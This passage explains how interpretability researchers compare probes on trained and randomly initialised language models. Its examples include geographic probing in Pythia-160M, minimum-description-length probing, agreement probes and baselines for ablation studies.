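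One way to isolate what training changed is to keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the layers above them. Méloux and colleagues did this with Pythia-160M, using probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers raised it slightly above the embeddings' level, and by the last layers the trained model was clearly ahead of the random models. Most of the geographical information was therefore in the embeddings, but the trained layers preserved it and added a little.

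The comparison between trained and untrained networks also depends on the measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) notes that probes can be surprisingly accurate on random models. But the number of bits needed to encode the labels, a measure Mohebbi and colleagues also used, differed greatly between trained and random models. A probe may eventually find the same information in both but need much more data to extract it from the random one.

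Researchers can also probe for properties that no single word reveals. After "The prints of every vase", a random network may contain traces of both a plural and a singular noun, but it has no learned way to mark which one is the subject. If a probe can predict the verb's number much better from the trained network than from the random one, word identity is an unlikely explanation.

Other comparisons avoid the objection because they use only the trained network. Chen's comparison with shuffled descriptions uses the same feature in the same model, so information that random networks also carry can't explain the gap between 0.331 and 0.013. Ablation studies also need a baseline within the trained model, such as ablating random heads from the same layers, because an untrained network already performs near chance and ablation can't lower its accuracy much.
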